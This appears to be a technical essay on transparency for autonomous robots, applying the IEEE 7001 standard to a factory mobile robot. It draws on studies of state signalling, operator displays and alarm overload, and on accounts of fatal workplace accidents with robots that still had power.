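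A higher level of transparency is also not necessarily safer. The "why" function explains an action only after the robot has taken it, whereas a manual or simulation can prepare someone for the action. For example, a worker who has read that a robot arm restarts without warning is better off when it swings than one who can only ask about it afterwards.

### The levels for the public and for certifiers

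For the public and bystanders, level 1 requires that a system be recognisable as autonomous. Level 2 adds information about its sensors and stored data, and higher levels require more.

For certifiers, the levels start with the maker's documents on verification and validation. In the worked examples by Winfield and colleagues, level 2 involves descriptions of the system and of how the maker validated it, and level 3 adds a simulation. The higher levels add source code, training data, and everything the certifier needs to repeat the maker's tests. The appropriate level depends on how dangerous the system's faults could be. Winfield and colleagues contrast a car's autopilot with a music recommendation system, whose faults are unlikely to endanger anyone's life.

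### Specifying a vacuum cleaner and assessing a toy bear

The standard has two procedures. A System Transparency Specification (STS) sets the transparency a planned system must have for each group. A System Transparency Assessment (STA) records the transparency an existing system has, with the evidence for each level. Winfield and colleagues illustrate each procedure with an invented product.

The STS is for a robot vacuum cleaner. Its maker, nextVac, already sells to households and now wants to sell to hospitals and care homes. Its staff visit these places, talk to their cleaners and managers, and record what transparency the new robot needs. The company then writes a product specification and does an ethical risk assessment, which covers harms such as deception and loss of privacy as well as physical injury. It repeats the cycle until the design is feasible and deals with the risks.

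For users, the nextVac specification requires a manual and an interactive visual guide (levels 1 and 2). It omits the "why" and "what if" functions because the robot has few behaviours, and lights and sounds will indicate them. For the public, it requires levels 1 and 2, which include visible cues showing where the sensors are. Certifiers receive a simulation (level 3), and investigators receive a log that includes high-level decisions (level 3). Lawyers can draw on a certified quality system, the ethical risk assessment, the company's ethical governance and audit trails of all three (level 4).

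Winfield and colleagues recommend giving reasons for the levels a specification leaves out, as the specification for the nextVac vacuum cleaner does for users and investigators. Readers can then challenge those reasons. For example, if a later model learned its own routes, "few behaviours" would no longer justify leaving out the "why" function.

For safety, this example cites the outdated 2011 edition of ISO 10218. A specification written now for an industrial robot should cite the 2025 edition. Conformity to that standard also leaves some questions open for a certifier. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing autonomous robots, points out that such standards evaluate physical matters like collision forces and emergency stops, but not whether a robot can recognise the limits of its authority or handle ambiguous instructions.

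The STA is for RoboTED, an internet-connected teddy bear with cameras for eyes, a chatbot, and limbs that let it shuffle and crawl. An earlier risk assessment found that children might become addicted to the bear or believe that it cared for them, and that parents might trust it too much. The STA assumes that the maker has since added a data recorder.

| Group | Level | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 1, 2 | A manual for parents that covers the risks, and an online visual guide for parents and children |
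| Public | 1 | The bear announces that it is a robot when it wakes |
| Certifiers | 2 | A toy safety certificate, and descriptions of the system and its validation |
| Investigators | 2 | A data log |
| Lawyers | 2 | An ethical risk assessment |

The row for the public is the most revealing, because the bear does not reach the level that covers sensors and stored data, even though a visiting child may play in front of its cameras. A single overall grade would have hidden this gap. The row for users is less informative, because it records that the manual warns parents about over-trust but not whether any parent has read the warning.

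### A specification for the factory robot

The employer in the example factory could write the following STS for the mobile robot. It uses the July wording for users, which is more specific about robots.

| Group | Required | Why | Declined, and why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users: operators and technicians | 1, 2, 3 | The manual covers all six states. The simulation lets new operators practise protective stops away from the arm. After an unexpected halt, the "why" function helps an operator decide whether to wait, steer the robot remotely or call a technician. | 4: the simulation covers the important situations, and someone might stake their safety on a wrong answer. 5: two operators could receive different accounts of the same state. |
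| Public and bystanders: workers on foot and visitors | 1, 2 | Lights and sounds indicate what the robot is doing. Marks on the scanner and camera show where its sensors are, and a notice explains what it records. | 3 to 5: more background information would not help anyone keep clear of the arm. |
| Certifiers | 3 | A simulation lets the certifier try dangerous encounters, such as a person stepping out from behind a pallet. | 4, 5: a laser scanner with its own conformity papers stops the robot, so the certifier can do without the source code. |
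| Investigators | 4 | The arm can injure someone, so the log must include the reasons for the robot's decisions. | 5: investigators can display the log with their own tools. |
| Lawyers and expert witnesses | 2 | A certified quality system and an ethical risk assessment show whether the maker considered problems such as over-trust. | 3 to 5: records of the maker's ethical governance would add little to a claim about one injury. |
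| Anyone beside the robot (an addition to the standard) | Current state, who is directing the robot, its next movement, how to stop it | The levels above do not require the robot to signal a movement in advance. | A full explanation: nobody beside a moving arm has time to read one. |

The last row fills the gap in the IEEE definition. Without it, the robot could meet every level in the table and still start moving beside a worker without warning. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI in physical machines, similarly lists "hardware state disclosure" as a need specific to such machines. On the factory robot, this would include whether the motors have power.

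Some of these choices could be disputed. A union representative might want level 3 for workers on foot too, since they are the people the arm could hit. The employer could reply that walking up to the robot to question it puts a worker within reach of the arm, and could offer the answers on a screen at the end of the aisle instead. The certifier's level also depends on the design. If the maker replaces the laser scanner with a camera that learns to recognise people, the employer should ask for details of the training data and the means to repeat the tests.

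### What "compliant with IEEE 7001" means

A system complies with the standard if it reaches level 1 for a single group. Under the July wording, a user manual is enough, and Winfield and colleagues expect almost every robot to come with one. A maker could therefore call the factory robot compliant even if it had no data log, no documents for certifiers and no information for people in the aisle.

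Winfield and colleagues acknowledge this. They consider it misleading to say only that a system is compliant, and want makers to publish the full STA, with a level and evidence for each group. They defend the low threshold by arguing that one level for one group may be adequate for some harmless products with a narrow use. For anything else, the necessary levels depend on the risks, and safety-critical systems will generally need higher ones.

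This is a reasonable defence of the standard, but it doesn't help a buyer who sees only the word "compliant" in a brochure. The buyer should ask for the STA and compare it with the STS row by row. Averaging the rows would be meaningless because the groups are independent, and a thorough audit trail for lawyers doesn't help an operator who cannot find out why the robot has stopped.

### Information provided and information understood

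A more serious weakness of the test of presence or absence is that a system can pass even if the operator learns very little from it. Suppose an operator presses the "why" button after a protective stop and the screen shows "Path obstructed, zone 2". An assessor could record level 3 because the function exists and the message is true, but the operator may not know where zone 2 is or that the robot will restart by itself.

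The standard's definition requires a meaningful form, and the August draft adds that designers should consider what people are likely to perceive and comprehend. A strict assessor could fail the message on these grounds, but another could pass it because the levels, like the Machinery Regulation, set no numerical threshold for comprehension.

Schor and colleagues surveyed 40 people who design or build algorithmic systems and interviewed 22 of them. They showed each interviewee one of the first three levels for users in IEEE 7001, with a scenario from the standard in which that level was recommended. One software engineer with 30 years' experience objected that level 1 did not specify who the users were, what they needed to know, or whether they would rather read or watch a video. When asked to decide whether a design had provided accessible information, the engineer said they "can't answer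 that question".

Only four of the 22 interviewees found the level of transparency they saw appropriate, while eleven found it appropriate under certain conditions and seven did not find it appropriate. One considered an explanation pointless if it came after users had handed over their data. This objection is stronger for a robot arm, which can injure someone before anyone asks why it moved.

The survey also casts doubt on the order of the levels. Each level in the standard is meant to be harder to provide than the one below, but 16 of the 32 people who rated interactive training material (level 2) thought it difficult, compared with 11 of 31 for the "why" function (level 3) and 12 of 31 for level 4. Level 5 was rated hardest, with 26 of 32 calling it difficult.

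These findings don't transfer directly to factories. The scenarios concerned video moderation and credit scoring, and most of the interviewees worked in France, often at small companies. Schor and colleagues asked designers for opinions but did not test any users. They also point out that many standards do not aim to give detailed design guidance. Still, if experienced designers cannot tell whether they have met level 1, two assessors may well disagree about it too.

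Winikoff, Thangarajah and Rodriguez (2025), in *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI*, found other gaps. An appendix to the standard assesses a medical diagnosis system and requires interactive information for clinicians and answers to "why" and "what if" questions. The assessment does not cover whether the answers match the system's actual reasoning, how confident the system is, or how far an explanation applies to other cases. It also does not require answers to contrastive questions, such as why the system chose one course instead of another, which people often ask. For example, an operator is more likely to ask why the robot went round by the loading bay instead of down the main aisle than why it moved at all.

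The scoresheet by Winikoff and colleagues covers these points, along with how well the system performs and where it should not be used. An employer could attach it to the STS as a more detailed version of levels 3 and 4. By their own account, only they had used it when they published it, and only to assess existing systems, not to specify new ones.

### The limits its drafters acknowledge

Winfield and colleagues describe several difficulties with the standard. Because the field is young, the drafters found it hard to judge what they could reasonably require. They could not always foresee what people would want transparency for, so they struggled to decide how to measure compliance. An alarm may work better than writing or speech when everyone nearby must know something at once. Explanations can make people overconfident in a system, and disclosure can conflict with security and privacy.

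The definitions in IEEE 7001 had to be general enough to cover both a chatbot and a vehicle, yet precise enough for an assessor to answer yes or no. Winfield and colleagues count it as a limitation that the standard lacks detailed design advice and that some higher levels relied on techniques that were not ready. Systems that learn are especially hard to explain and verify, but they argue that assessing them is still worthwhile because an assessment is most useful when it exposes gaps.

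Understanding is hard to specify largely because its purpose varies. A general standard cannot set a pass mark for comprehension, because a parent choosing a toy and an operator beside a powered robot arm need to understand different things at different speeds. The employer who writes an STS knows the purpose and can state it. An assessor can check the requirement "the operator can tell from the message whether the robot will restart by itself", but "the operator can find out why the robot stopped" does not specify what the operator needs to understand.

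### Use of the standard since publication

Winfield and colleagues suggested judging the standard's success by whether people apply it to real systems and whether it leads to more specialised standards, such as for vehicles or healthcare. There is little evidence of either. IEEE lists no active projects for the working group that wrote the standard, and no assessment of a working industrial robot under it seems to have been published in 2025 or 2026. Makers may have assessed their systems privately, since they are not obliged to publish the results.

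Researchers who put robots into real buildings have also assessed transparency by surveying users. In *From Framework to Reliable Practice*, Oruma, Colomo-Palacios and Gkioulos (2026) followed a security framework called SecuRoPS when they installed a robot receptionist at a Norwegian university college and surveyed 35 staff and students about its safety, privacy and transparency. The survey recorded how transparent the robot seemed to them, whereas an IEEE 7001 assessor would have looked for particular features. A robot can do well on either measure while its users misunderstand what it will do next.

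A newer standard, ISO/IEC 12792, is a taxonomy of information about AI systems that shows how each element relates to the aims of different stakeholders (ISO/IEC, 2025). It could help an employer decide what a manual or notice should contain.

### Language models and the "why" and "what if" levels

In 2021, Winfield and colleagues considered levels 3 and 4 beyond the state of the art in robotics. Language models have since made it much easier to turn a robot's records into plain answers, and *Ontological grounding for sound and natural robot explanations via large language models* (2026) describes many studies that do this. *Personalised Explanations in Long-term Human-Robot Interactions* (2025), for instance, gave a model descriptions of a robot's abilities and its actions over the past five minutes. The model then answered questions about events, failures and abilities for a hospital patrol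 robot and a kitchen robot.

In *HEXAR*, Love, Gebellí and colleagues (2026) built a "why" function for a mobile robot that does household tasks. The robot has a task planner and four skills, including navigation and asking people for help, and each of these five parts has its own explainer. When a user asks a question, the software first checks whether the latest plan was invalid or a skill failed. If so, it sends the question to the explainer for that part. Otherwise, a language model chooses the explainer that best fits the question.

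The explainer for navigation filters repetitive lines out of the logs, then uses a language model to read them. The explainer for speech fills in a fixed template because it covers only one failure. The explainer for asking people for help uses a causal model to work out what would have led to a different result, then a language model to rephrase the answer.

Love and colleagues compared this design with two simpler ones across 180 combinations of situation and question. Their design identified the root cause more often, produced fewer false statements and took less time. It used a fairly small language model that runs on a consumer graphics card, so a factory could run it without sending its logs to an outside company.

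Level 3 therefore looks practical for the factory robot, provided it keeps good records. Love and colleagues note that the quality of an explanation may depend on what the robot logs. A more capable language model will not help if the robot records that it stopped but not which scanner caused the stop. However, their robot worked in a home rather than a factory, and they measured the accuracy and speed of explanations, not whether anybody understood them.

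The older methods remain useful. Winikoff and colleagues looked at a service robot whose planner logs what it did and why. Its explanations were reliable, but developers had to assemble them by hand. A simulated search-and-rescue system produced explanations from its logs automatically. They also asked ChatGPT for travel suggestions. It answered many kinds of question, but they found no assurance that its answers reflected its actual reasons. For the factory robot, a language model should therefore only put the log's contents into words, without adding causes of its own.

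Level 4 is harder because it involves "what if" questions, and a log records only what has happened. To answer them, a model needs information about how the robot's parts work together. *Can Large Language Models Assist the Comprehension of ROS2 Software Architectures?* (2026) tested nine language models with 1,230 questions about three systems built with ROS 2, a common software framework for robots. The models could answer questions about the architecture accurately, but some made repeated errors about how parts of a system communicate. For the factory robot, such an error could produce the answer that the scanner stops the arm, when in fact it stops only the wheels.

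A safer way to provide level 4 is to run the robot's own control software in a simulation of the situation the operator describes, and use the language model only to interpret the question and word the result. The answer's accuracy then depends on how closely the simulation matches the real robot and aisle, which the maker can check by staging some of the same situations with the robot itself. An employer who later adds level 4 to the STS should require that check, and should bar anyone from using the function to decide whether it is safe to step into the robot's path.

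## Showing people the machine's state and who controls it

The employer's specification requires the factory robot to show anyone beside it what state it is in, who is directing it, how it will move next and how to stop it. The designer still has to choose which states need a signal, who should receive it, whether to use light, sound, a screen or the robot's own motion, and how long before a movement the signal should start. The critical state is "waiting but energised", because a robot in that state looks the same as one that is switched off.

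### Stopped robots that still had power

In June 1999, a 23-year-old worker at a Nebraska meat-packing plant went to watch a technician repair a conveyor. The technician had switched off that conveyor, but not the robotic platform that collected boxes from a second conveyor just below. According to *Machine Operator Crushed by Robotic Platform*, a report from the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, the worker apparently stepped onto the lower conveyor for a better view. His foot broke a light beam meant to detect boxes, and the platform, which weighed about 300 pounds, came down 10 to 15 feet and killed him.

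The company's procedure, posted on the conveyor, required the technician to lock out the platform as well. A sign reading "conveyor off" would have been true but would not have helped the technician. A display therefore has to show whether each part that can move has power, including parts that nobody is working on.

A robot can also stand still as part of its normal cycle. MIFACE's *Mold Setter's Head Struck By a Cycling Single-side Gantry Robot*, from Michigan's programme for investigating deaths at work, describes a robot that travelled along an overhead frame to collect parts from a moulding machine. It ran a cycle of about 50 seconds and paused at a home position between collections. In January 2001, a worker who had already clocked out climbed onto the machine, perhaps to look for borrowed tools, and put his head in the robot's path during a pause. The robot struck him when it moved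 to collect the next part. He had watched the machine through its gate less than a minute earlier, so he may well have known it was running but not when the robot would move.

People approach machines to clear faults. ISHN's *Temp worker crushed to death by robot*, a trade magazine account, reports that when an assembly line stopped in Alabama in 2016, a 20-year-old temporary worker and three colleagues entered a robotic station to clear a sensor fault. The robot restarted abruptly and crushed her. The employer pleaded guilty in 2020 and had to pay $1.5 million in fines and restitution, according to The Star's *Robot crushes 20-year-old worker to death at car parts supplier's facility* (2023).

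ISHN's *Friskier robots can be riskier robots* describes another case, in which a worker freeing a jammed robot arm tripped an electric eye, and the arm cycled and struck him. His employer contended that nobody needed to lock out the power because the robot could not move while the gate was open. The worker mistakenly believed the robot was safe, and company practice rested on the same belief.

Layne (2023), in *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, found 41 deaths. In 32 of them, a robot moving under its own power struck the person. Someone was maintaining the robot in 24 cases, and at least 12 of those involved unjamming it, cleaning a sensor or troubleshooting. Only seven of the 41 robots were mobile, but Layne describes an earlier investigation of a case similar to the factory example, where a laser-guided forklift reactivated and crushed a worker who was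 removing debris from it. Death records rarely establish what the victim believed, so nobody can count how many people mistakenly thought the robot was inactive.

After a death in 1984, NIOSH's *Fatal Accident Summary Report* recommended teaching workers, "If the robot is stopped, don't assume that it will remain stopped." Removing the dangerous state is a better remedy. According to *Working with robots* (Etherton and Collins, 1990), a car parts plant changed its system after a robot killed an operator in 1986, so that drive power was cut automatically if the robot stayed stopped beyond a set time.

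The factory robot could do the same after, say, a minute of waiting at a cell. But if the next signal from the cell restored the power and moved the arm, the worker would be no safer. Restoring power should require a deliberate action by someone who can see that the area is empty. During shorter waits, the robot still needs a signal in addition to its scanner.

### Which states to show, and to whom

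A worker on foot needs to know whether the robot can move without anyone restarting it, which takes three signals to show. The worker does not need to tell all six states apart.

| Signal | States | What the worker should do |
|---|---|---|
| Moving | Automatic, remotely driven | Keep out of its path |
| Still, may move | Waiting but energised, protective stop, any fault with the power on | Stay out of the arm's reach |
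| Power off | Emergency stop, and a fault only if the power is confirmed off | Walk past; it needs a restart |

The Alabama death is a reason not to give workers on foot a separate "fault" signal, though many designers would include one, usually a red light. A robot that has reported a fault may still have power and may restart when someone clears the fault. The "power off" signal is meant only for people walking past, and a technician who reaches into the machine has to lock out the power whatever the lamp shows.

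Operators need to see all six states, what caused the current one and what will end it. The remote driver also needs to see whether the robot is receiving and obeying commands. A technician needs to see the power status of the base, the arm, the gripper and the cell separately, because showing a single "off" for the whole robot could lead to a repeat of the Nebraska accident.

### Lights, speech, motion and the floor

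Lights are cheap and visible from a distance, but people do not always know what they mean. In *Legible and Intuitive Multi-modal Robot State and Intent Communication*, Schreiter, Rüppel and colleagues (2026) compared two ways for a wheeled robot to communicate. One was a strip of coloured lights on its base, and the other was a small humanoid figure on top that spoke, pointed and turned its head. They showed videos to 97 people online and the robot itself to 139 visitors at a Munich museum.

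| Message | Understood from lights | Understood from the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Error | 77% | 91% |
| Request for attention | 39% | 85% |
| Turning left | 33% | 77% |

These results combine both settings. On average, people understood 65% of the messages online but only 35% in the museum, and the drop was larger for the lights than for the figure. Unlike a worker carrying a box through a factory, the museum visitors were watching the robot on purpose, in an enclosed area, with a sound to mark the start of each message.

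Schreiter and colleagues conclude that lights convey errors as effectively as the figure does, although their own test found a significant difference. More usefully, they found that people recognise red as a sign of trouble but cannot tell what is wrong. The robot used the same pulsing red for an internal error and a blocked path, and 77% of participants took the blocked-path signal for an error. When idle, the robot pulsed green, a common industrial signal for "normal" or "ready". On the factory robot, a green light could lead a worker to step within reach of a live arm. Amber with the words "MAY MOVE" would be better.

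*Do Robots Need Body Language?* (Cohen, Bharath and colleagues, 2026) found that people predicted a robot's next action most accurately when it used speech or text. In an online experiment, 210 people watched short videos of a four-legged robot and were asked what it would do next. With no signal, about 14% of answers were correct. Body movements such as leaning into a turn raised this to about 44%, lights to 58%, speech to 82% and text to 88%. Combining signals did not improve accuracy beyond that of speech or text alone.

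People who saw no signal still rated their confidence at about 4.7 out of 7, although most of their predictions were wrong. Workers beside an unmarked robot may therefore feel no need to ask what it will do. Cohen and colleagues warn that video may exaggerate the advantage of text and speech, since noise and viewing angle can make them harder to hear or read around a real robot. Workers in the aisle also won't all read the same language, so the factory robot should pair its words with a colour and a symbol that the employer explains in training.

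A robot can signal through its motion without extra hardware. Bergman, Bedaf and colleagues, in *Can I Just Pass by?*, had 30 people walk towards a mock-up of a factory transport robot. For half of them, it drove straight ahead and stopped in front of them; for the other half, it curved to its right. The curved path made the robot's intentions easier to understand, by the participants' ratings, but did not make its behaviour more predictable. Motion also cannot show the critical state, because a waiting robot isn't moving.

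A projector can mark the floor that the base or arm is about to cross, so the worker sees where the danger is without interpreting a code. None of these three experiments tested floor projection, so an employer who wants it should try it in the actual aisle, where sunlight, dust and pallets may hide the image. Sound reaches people who are looking elsewhere, so it suits the moment before a restart. But if the robot beeps all day, people will have trouble picking out the beep that matters.

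### How far ahead to signal

The signal has to start early enough for a person to notice it, understand it and move. If each of these takes a worker beside the arm one second, the robot has to signal for at least three seconds before it moves. These figures are invented, and the maker should replace them with times measured among the people who will use the aisle. At 200 restarts in a shift, a three-second warning would take ten minutes out of production, so the maker can expect pressure to shorten it.

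The distance between a moving robot and a person determines how long the person has to react. Bergman and colleagues cite earlier work in which a robot began to move aside 6 metres from the person. If both approach at 1.4 metres per second, a brisk walking pace, they meet in just over two seconds. A turn signal that starts when they are closer than that leaves little time to react.

Signalling much earlier causes a different problem, because the robot may change its plan. If it projects a left turn ten seconds ahead and then goes straight, workers learn to ignore the projection. The operator can use a longer forecast, such as "will need help at cell 4 in about two minutes", since a wrong one only takes up some of the operator's attention. In remote driving, the software has no information about the driver's next move. The robot can signal a turn in advance only if the driver has to indicate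 it first, as in a car, or if the robot delays each change of direction while it signals.

### The agent transparency model

Designers of operators' screens often start from the Situation Awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model, which Chen and colleagues published at the US Army Research Laboratory in 2014. An agent here is automation that pursues a goal with some independence. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* defines the model's three levels. Level 1 covers the agent's goals, intentions and proposed actions. Level 2 covers the reasoning behind them, and level 3 covers the projected outcomes and their uncertainty. These levels correspond roughly to Endsley's levels of perception, comprehension and projection.

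For the factory robot waiting at a cell, the model might lead to this design.

| Level | Operator's screen | Beside the robot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Waiting at cell 4 to collect a part. Motors live." | Amber light and "MAY MOVE" |
| 2 | "The cell has not finished the part." | Nothing |
| 3 | "Will start when the cell signals, probably in 20 to 40 seconds." | A tone and a band of light on the floor for three seconds before the arm moves |

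As the employer specified, the worker gets levels 1 and 3 but not level 2. Experiments give little guidance on this combination. Van de Merwe and colleagues found that every experiment in their review increased transparency by adding to the information already shown.

The model also leaves out who is in control, since it assumes that the agent makes the decisions. When a person drives the robot remotely, its software has no goal or reasoning of its own to report. A designer who follows the model should add a line showing who is directing the robot and how to take over.

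Researchers disagree in practice about what belongs at each level of the SAT model. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency* (Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe, 2020) reviewed attempts to validate the model and found that designers had put the same kind of information at different levels, sometimes within one interface. It concluded that the evidence was inconsistent and that it was premature to accept the model as validated. For example, *Transparency in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Interaction* (Patel, Ramaswamy and colleagues, 2021) classified its interface's log of other operators' last three commands as level 3, although the log shows the past and level 3 is meant for projections. A purchase contract should therefore list the items the screen must show rather than require "SAT level 3".

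### Experiments with operators

The review by van de Merwe and colleagues covers 17 experiments on automation that shows operators its workings, in fields such as military drones, aviation and driving. The evidence is weaker than that number suggests, because twelve of the experiments used people without expertise in the field, typically students or local residents, and only nine measured situation awareness. Samples ranged from 10 to 176 people. The results depended on the participants' task.

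| Task | Experiments | Result of more transparency |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting or rejecting the automation's proposals | 6 | Generally more correct decisions, with no added workload |
| Supervising the automation and stepping in | 5 | Moderately better awareness and performance, with exceptions |
| Only watching | 6 | Unclear |

The control-room operator in the example factory mainly supervises, so the review gives moderate support for a more informative screen. It gives much less support for signals in the aisle, because its participants used, supervised or watched the automation but didn't have to walk past it.

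The experiment closest to the factory robot was one of the exceptions. Participants supervised a simple robot on a track and put it back when it strayed. The robot reported what it detected and what it was doing, and in one version it also reported the outcome it predicted, such as avoiding a collision. This addition did not improve awareness or performance. Participants reported a higher workload, which the experimenters attributed to the extra reading.

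Nuclear control rooms provide the best test of transparency with professionals. Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, ran three experiments with licensed crews in full-scale simulators. In the first two, the displays showed automation that worked on individual components, such as controllers and protection systems. Much of this information appeared next to the relevant component. Operators responded faster to problems, detected more of them and found the work less complex. Their situation awareness improved only in the second experiment, in which spoken messages reported which equipment had failed and why. The messages in the first experiment left out the reason.

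In the third experiment, an automatic agent carried out the procedure for starting up the whole plant. Separate displays showed the current step, any alerts, and the agent's past and upcoming actions. Crews with these displays had no better awareness and no lower workload than crews without them, and were worse at detecting when the plant deviated from its expected course. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that the operators had to watch both the plant and the agent, and that the separate displays drew their attention away from the plant.

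The third experiment changed the type of automation and also moved the information to separate screens, so either change could explain the difference. The result therefore doesn't show that agents are unsuited to transparency. The experiment appears to be the 2009 control-room study described as complicated and exploratory in slides published by SINTEF (2018), a Norwegian research institute. That study also varied staffing, overview displays and scenario complexity.

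For the factory robot, the safer choice is to put the agent's information where the operator already looks. If the operator follows the robots on a factory map, each robot's mode, power and next movement should appear beside its symbol. A separate "robot reasoning" window would resemble the design that failed in the third experiment.

Later research has mostly replicated the finding about proposals. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* summarises studies in which transparency typically made people better at accepting good advice and rejecting bad advice, usually without slowing them down. In some studies, it had no benefit or made people too ready to agree with the automation. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, also found that more transparency improved accuracy, but that letting operators choose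 the amount was no better than a fixed setting. A maker therefore has to decide what the screen shows by default rather than leave the choice to operators.

### When control is shared

It is harder to tell who is directing a robot when it accepts commands from more than one source at a time. In the experiment by Patel and colleagues, 18 people worked in pairs to direct nine small robots from tablets. If both partners commanded the same robot, it followed the latest command. The partners understood each other's intentions best when the interface showed information both on the robots and at the edges of the screen, and worst when it showed none. One feature let a person reserve an object, which then appeared as locked on the partner's screen. The control room could similarly label a robot "driven from desk 2" on every other screen.

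Control can also be divided within a single movement. In shared autonomy, software guesses what the person wants and adds its own steering to theirs:

movement = (1 − α) × person's command + α × software's command

The share α lies between 0 and 1 and rises with the software's confidence in its guess. At α = 0.75, the software's command counts three times as much as the person's. The two share control, and the balance changes from moment to moment.

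Belsare, Karimi and colleagues (2026), in *What Is My Robot Thinking?*, tested what people need to see in such a system. Twenty-five participants used joysticks to steer a robot arm that put groceries on shelves or sorted recycling. The software predicted which object each person wanted. It either hid this prediction or revealed it in one of four ways, by picture or speech and with little or much detail. The simple picture put a box around the predicted object, while the detailed one put boxes around all the candidates, with a percentage for each. The steering software stayed the same throughout, so differences in the results came from the display and how people responded to it.

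All four displays increased the share of time the software's guess matched the person's goal and reduced how often the guess changed. They did not differ significantly on either measure, so showing the software's current guess was enough. Trust rose significantly only with the simple picture in the cluttered sorting task, from 4.56 to 5.52 out of 7. Preferences depended on the task. For the shelves, 52% preferred the detailed picture and 24% the simple one, while for sorting, 16% preferred the detailed picture and 48% the simple one. Hardly anyone chose detailed speech, and one participant found it too distracting.

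The participants came from a university campus and no one else was near the arm, so the study doesn't show what a bystander would need. Still, if the factory robot steers jointly with its remote driver, the driver's screen should mark the place the software is steering toward. None of the four displays showed α, but a driver who has to override the software also needs to know how strongly it is steering. Otherwise, a weak response to the joystick could look like a broken link.

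### Where the display gets its data

Even a well-designed signal is dangerous if its data are wrong. A factory robot typically has at least two controllers. The task software plans the route and moves the base and arm. A separate safety controller reads the scanner and the emergency stop, and can stop the motors regardless of the task software's commands. A screen that takes all its data from the task software can therefore show a state that differs from the safety controller's.

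If a worker steps in front of the robot and the safety controller stops it, the screen may still show "Driving to cell 4" because the task software has an unfinished order to go there. It is worse if the task software reports "idle" after a job while the motors still have power. The interface by Patel and colleagues showed three states on each robot, "Idle", "Reach" and "Error", which describe the task, not whether the motors have power. These labels were adequate for moving objects in a laboratory, but "Idle" on a factory screen could lead a technician to approach a live arm.

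Each item on a display should come from the part of the robot that determines it.

| Item | Source |
|---|---|
| Power on the motors | A sensor at the switch that cuts the power, read by the safety controller |
| Protective or emergency stop | The safety controller |
| Mode, and who is directing the robot | The component that decides whose commands the robot obeys |
| Next movement | The motion planner, within the limits the safety controller allows |
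| Reason for a stop | The controller that ordered it |

The power status needs a sensor because a worn switch can stick and leave the power on after an order to cut it. If two sources conflict, the display should show the more dangerous state and alert the operator. It should not show both and leave people to work out which is right, because contradictory signals are a poor warning. In the experiment by Cohen and colleagues, viewers who saw contradictory signals were no less confident in their predictions than viewers who saw no signal.

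A display can also freeze. If the screen stops updating while the robot is in an emergency stop, it will still show "power off" after someone has restarted the robot. To prevent this, the robot can attach a time and a running number to each message. At ten updates a second, the rate Patel and colleagues used, five missing messages mean the displayed state is half a second old. The screen should then show "unknown, treat as live" instead. Because frozen software cannot check itself, a separate timer has to blank the screen if the program stops responding.

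If an unlit lamp means "power off", a live robot with a burnt-out bulb looks safe. The robot should instead have a lamp that lights when the power is off, run from a supply that the emergency stop does not cut. The employer should teach workers to treat a robot with no lamp lit as live.

The remote driver's camera picture can freeze too, and an old image of an empty aisle looks the same as a current one. European law requires the robot to stop if it does not receive the driver's control signal, but that signal may still arrive when the picture has frozen. The robot should therefore also stop, or at least slow down, when the driver's screen no longer confirms that it has received new images.

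Up-to-date data from the right controller can still be false if a sensor is faulty. Skraaning and colleagues describe this problem in the Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner whose software pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated too steep a climb. In two fatal crashes, the sensor was wrong. The pilots had no display of what the software was doing, and neither their training nor their manual covered it. Boeing had considered a light to show that the software had failed, but the light would not have shown that the software had activated. A message such as "nose down: climb too steep" would have shown the pilots what the software was doing, but the stated reason would have been false. The display would also have needed a reading from another sensor to expose the error.

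The factory robot has the same problem if its scanner has a dirty window and the screen shows "path clear" based on that scanner alone. A correct reading can also leave out what the operator needs to know. In December 2024, an 18-year-old entered a robotic enclosure to clean a sensor, and the sensors at the entrance stopped the robot. *Relied on Robot Cage Door Interlock*, an account of his death on the safety website SAFTENG, reports that a coworker who didn't know he was inside then reset the machine from the control panel. An indicator reading "entrance clear" could have been accurate at that moment. Before anyone restarts the factory robot, the panel should require confirmation that the whole area is empty, either from sensors that cover all of it or from a person who has looked.

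## When disclosing the system's state makes operation less safe

Accurate information about the factory robot can still make work beside it more dangerous. It can distract people from the arm, lead an operator to follow a mistaken request, help an intruder, or be used in place of a safety guard. Answering a question can also keep the robot in an unsafe position. The employer should weigh these risks for each message before adding it to the specification.

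### Too many signals

In July 1994, a lightning strike upset the process at an oil refinery in Milford Haven, Wales. Over the next few hours, alarms reached the control room at an estimated rate of more than one every two to three seconds, according to Human Factors 101's *Alarm management*. Several operators failed to notice liquid building up in a vessel, which overfilled and led to an explosion. In the last 11 minutes, two operators had to recognise, acknowledge and act on 275 alarms.

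Engineers in the process industries now have figures for how many alarms one person can handle. The figures below come from the IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021), which draws on the main alarm standards.

| Measure, for one operator's console | Target | Poor |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of alarms in ten minutes | About 1 | More than 2 |
| Highest number in any ten minutes | 10 or fewer | More than 20 |
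| Share of time in an alarm flood (more than ten alarms in ten minutes) | Under 1% | Over 2.5% |

The target of one alarm every ten minutes assumes that an operator needs about that long to assess a problem, correct it and see the process recover. The figures suit large plants with central control rooms, and other industries have to adjust them. An operator can deal with a halted robot in less time, so factory operators could probably handle more frequent alarms. But the guidance warns that if the rate is too high even in normal running, operators stop believing alarms and habitually ignore them.

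Suppose the factory robot restarts 200 times in an eight-hour shift and sends the control room an alarm each time. The operator would get about four alarms every ten minutes from that robot. Five such robots would send about 21 every ten minutes, which would keep the operator in an alarm flood for the whole shift even though every alarm was true.

*Why is alarm management an issue?*, from Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, gives a test for which alarms to keep. Every alarm should be useful, have a defined response and leave the operator enough time to carry it out. A routine restart fails this test because the operator has nothing to do. The restart can appear as a change of colour on the factory map, and the robot can sound an alarm only when a halt lasts more than, say, two minutes.

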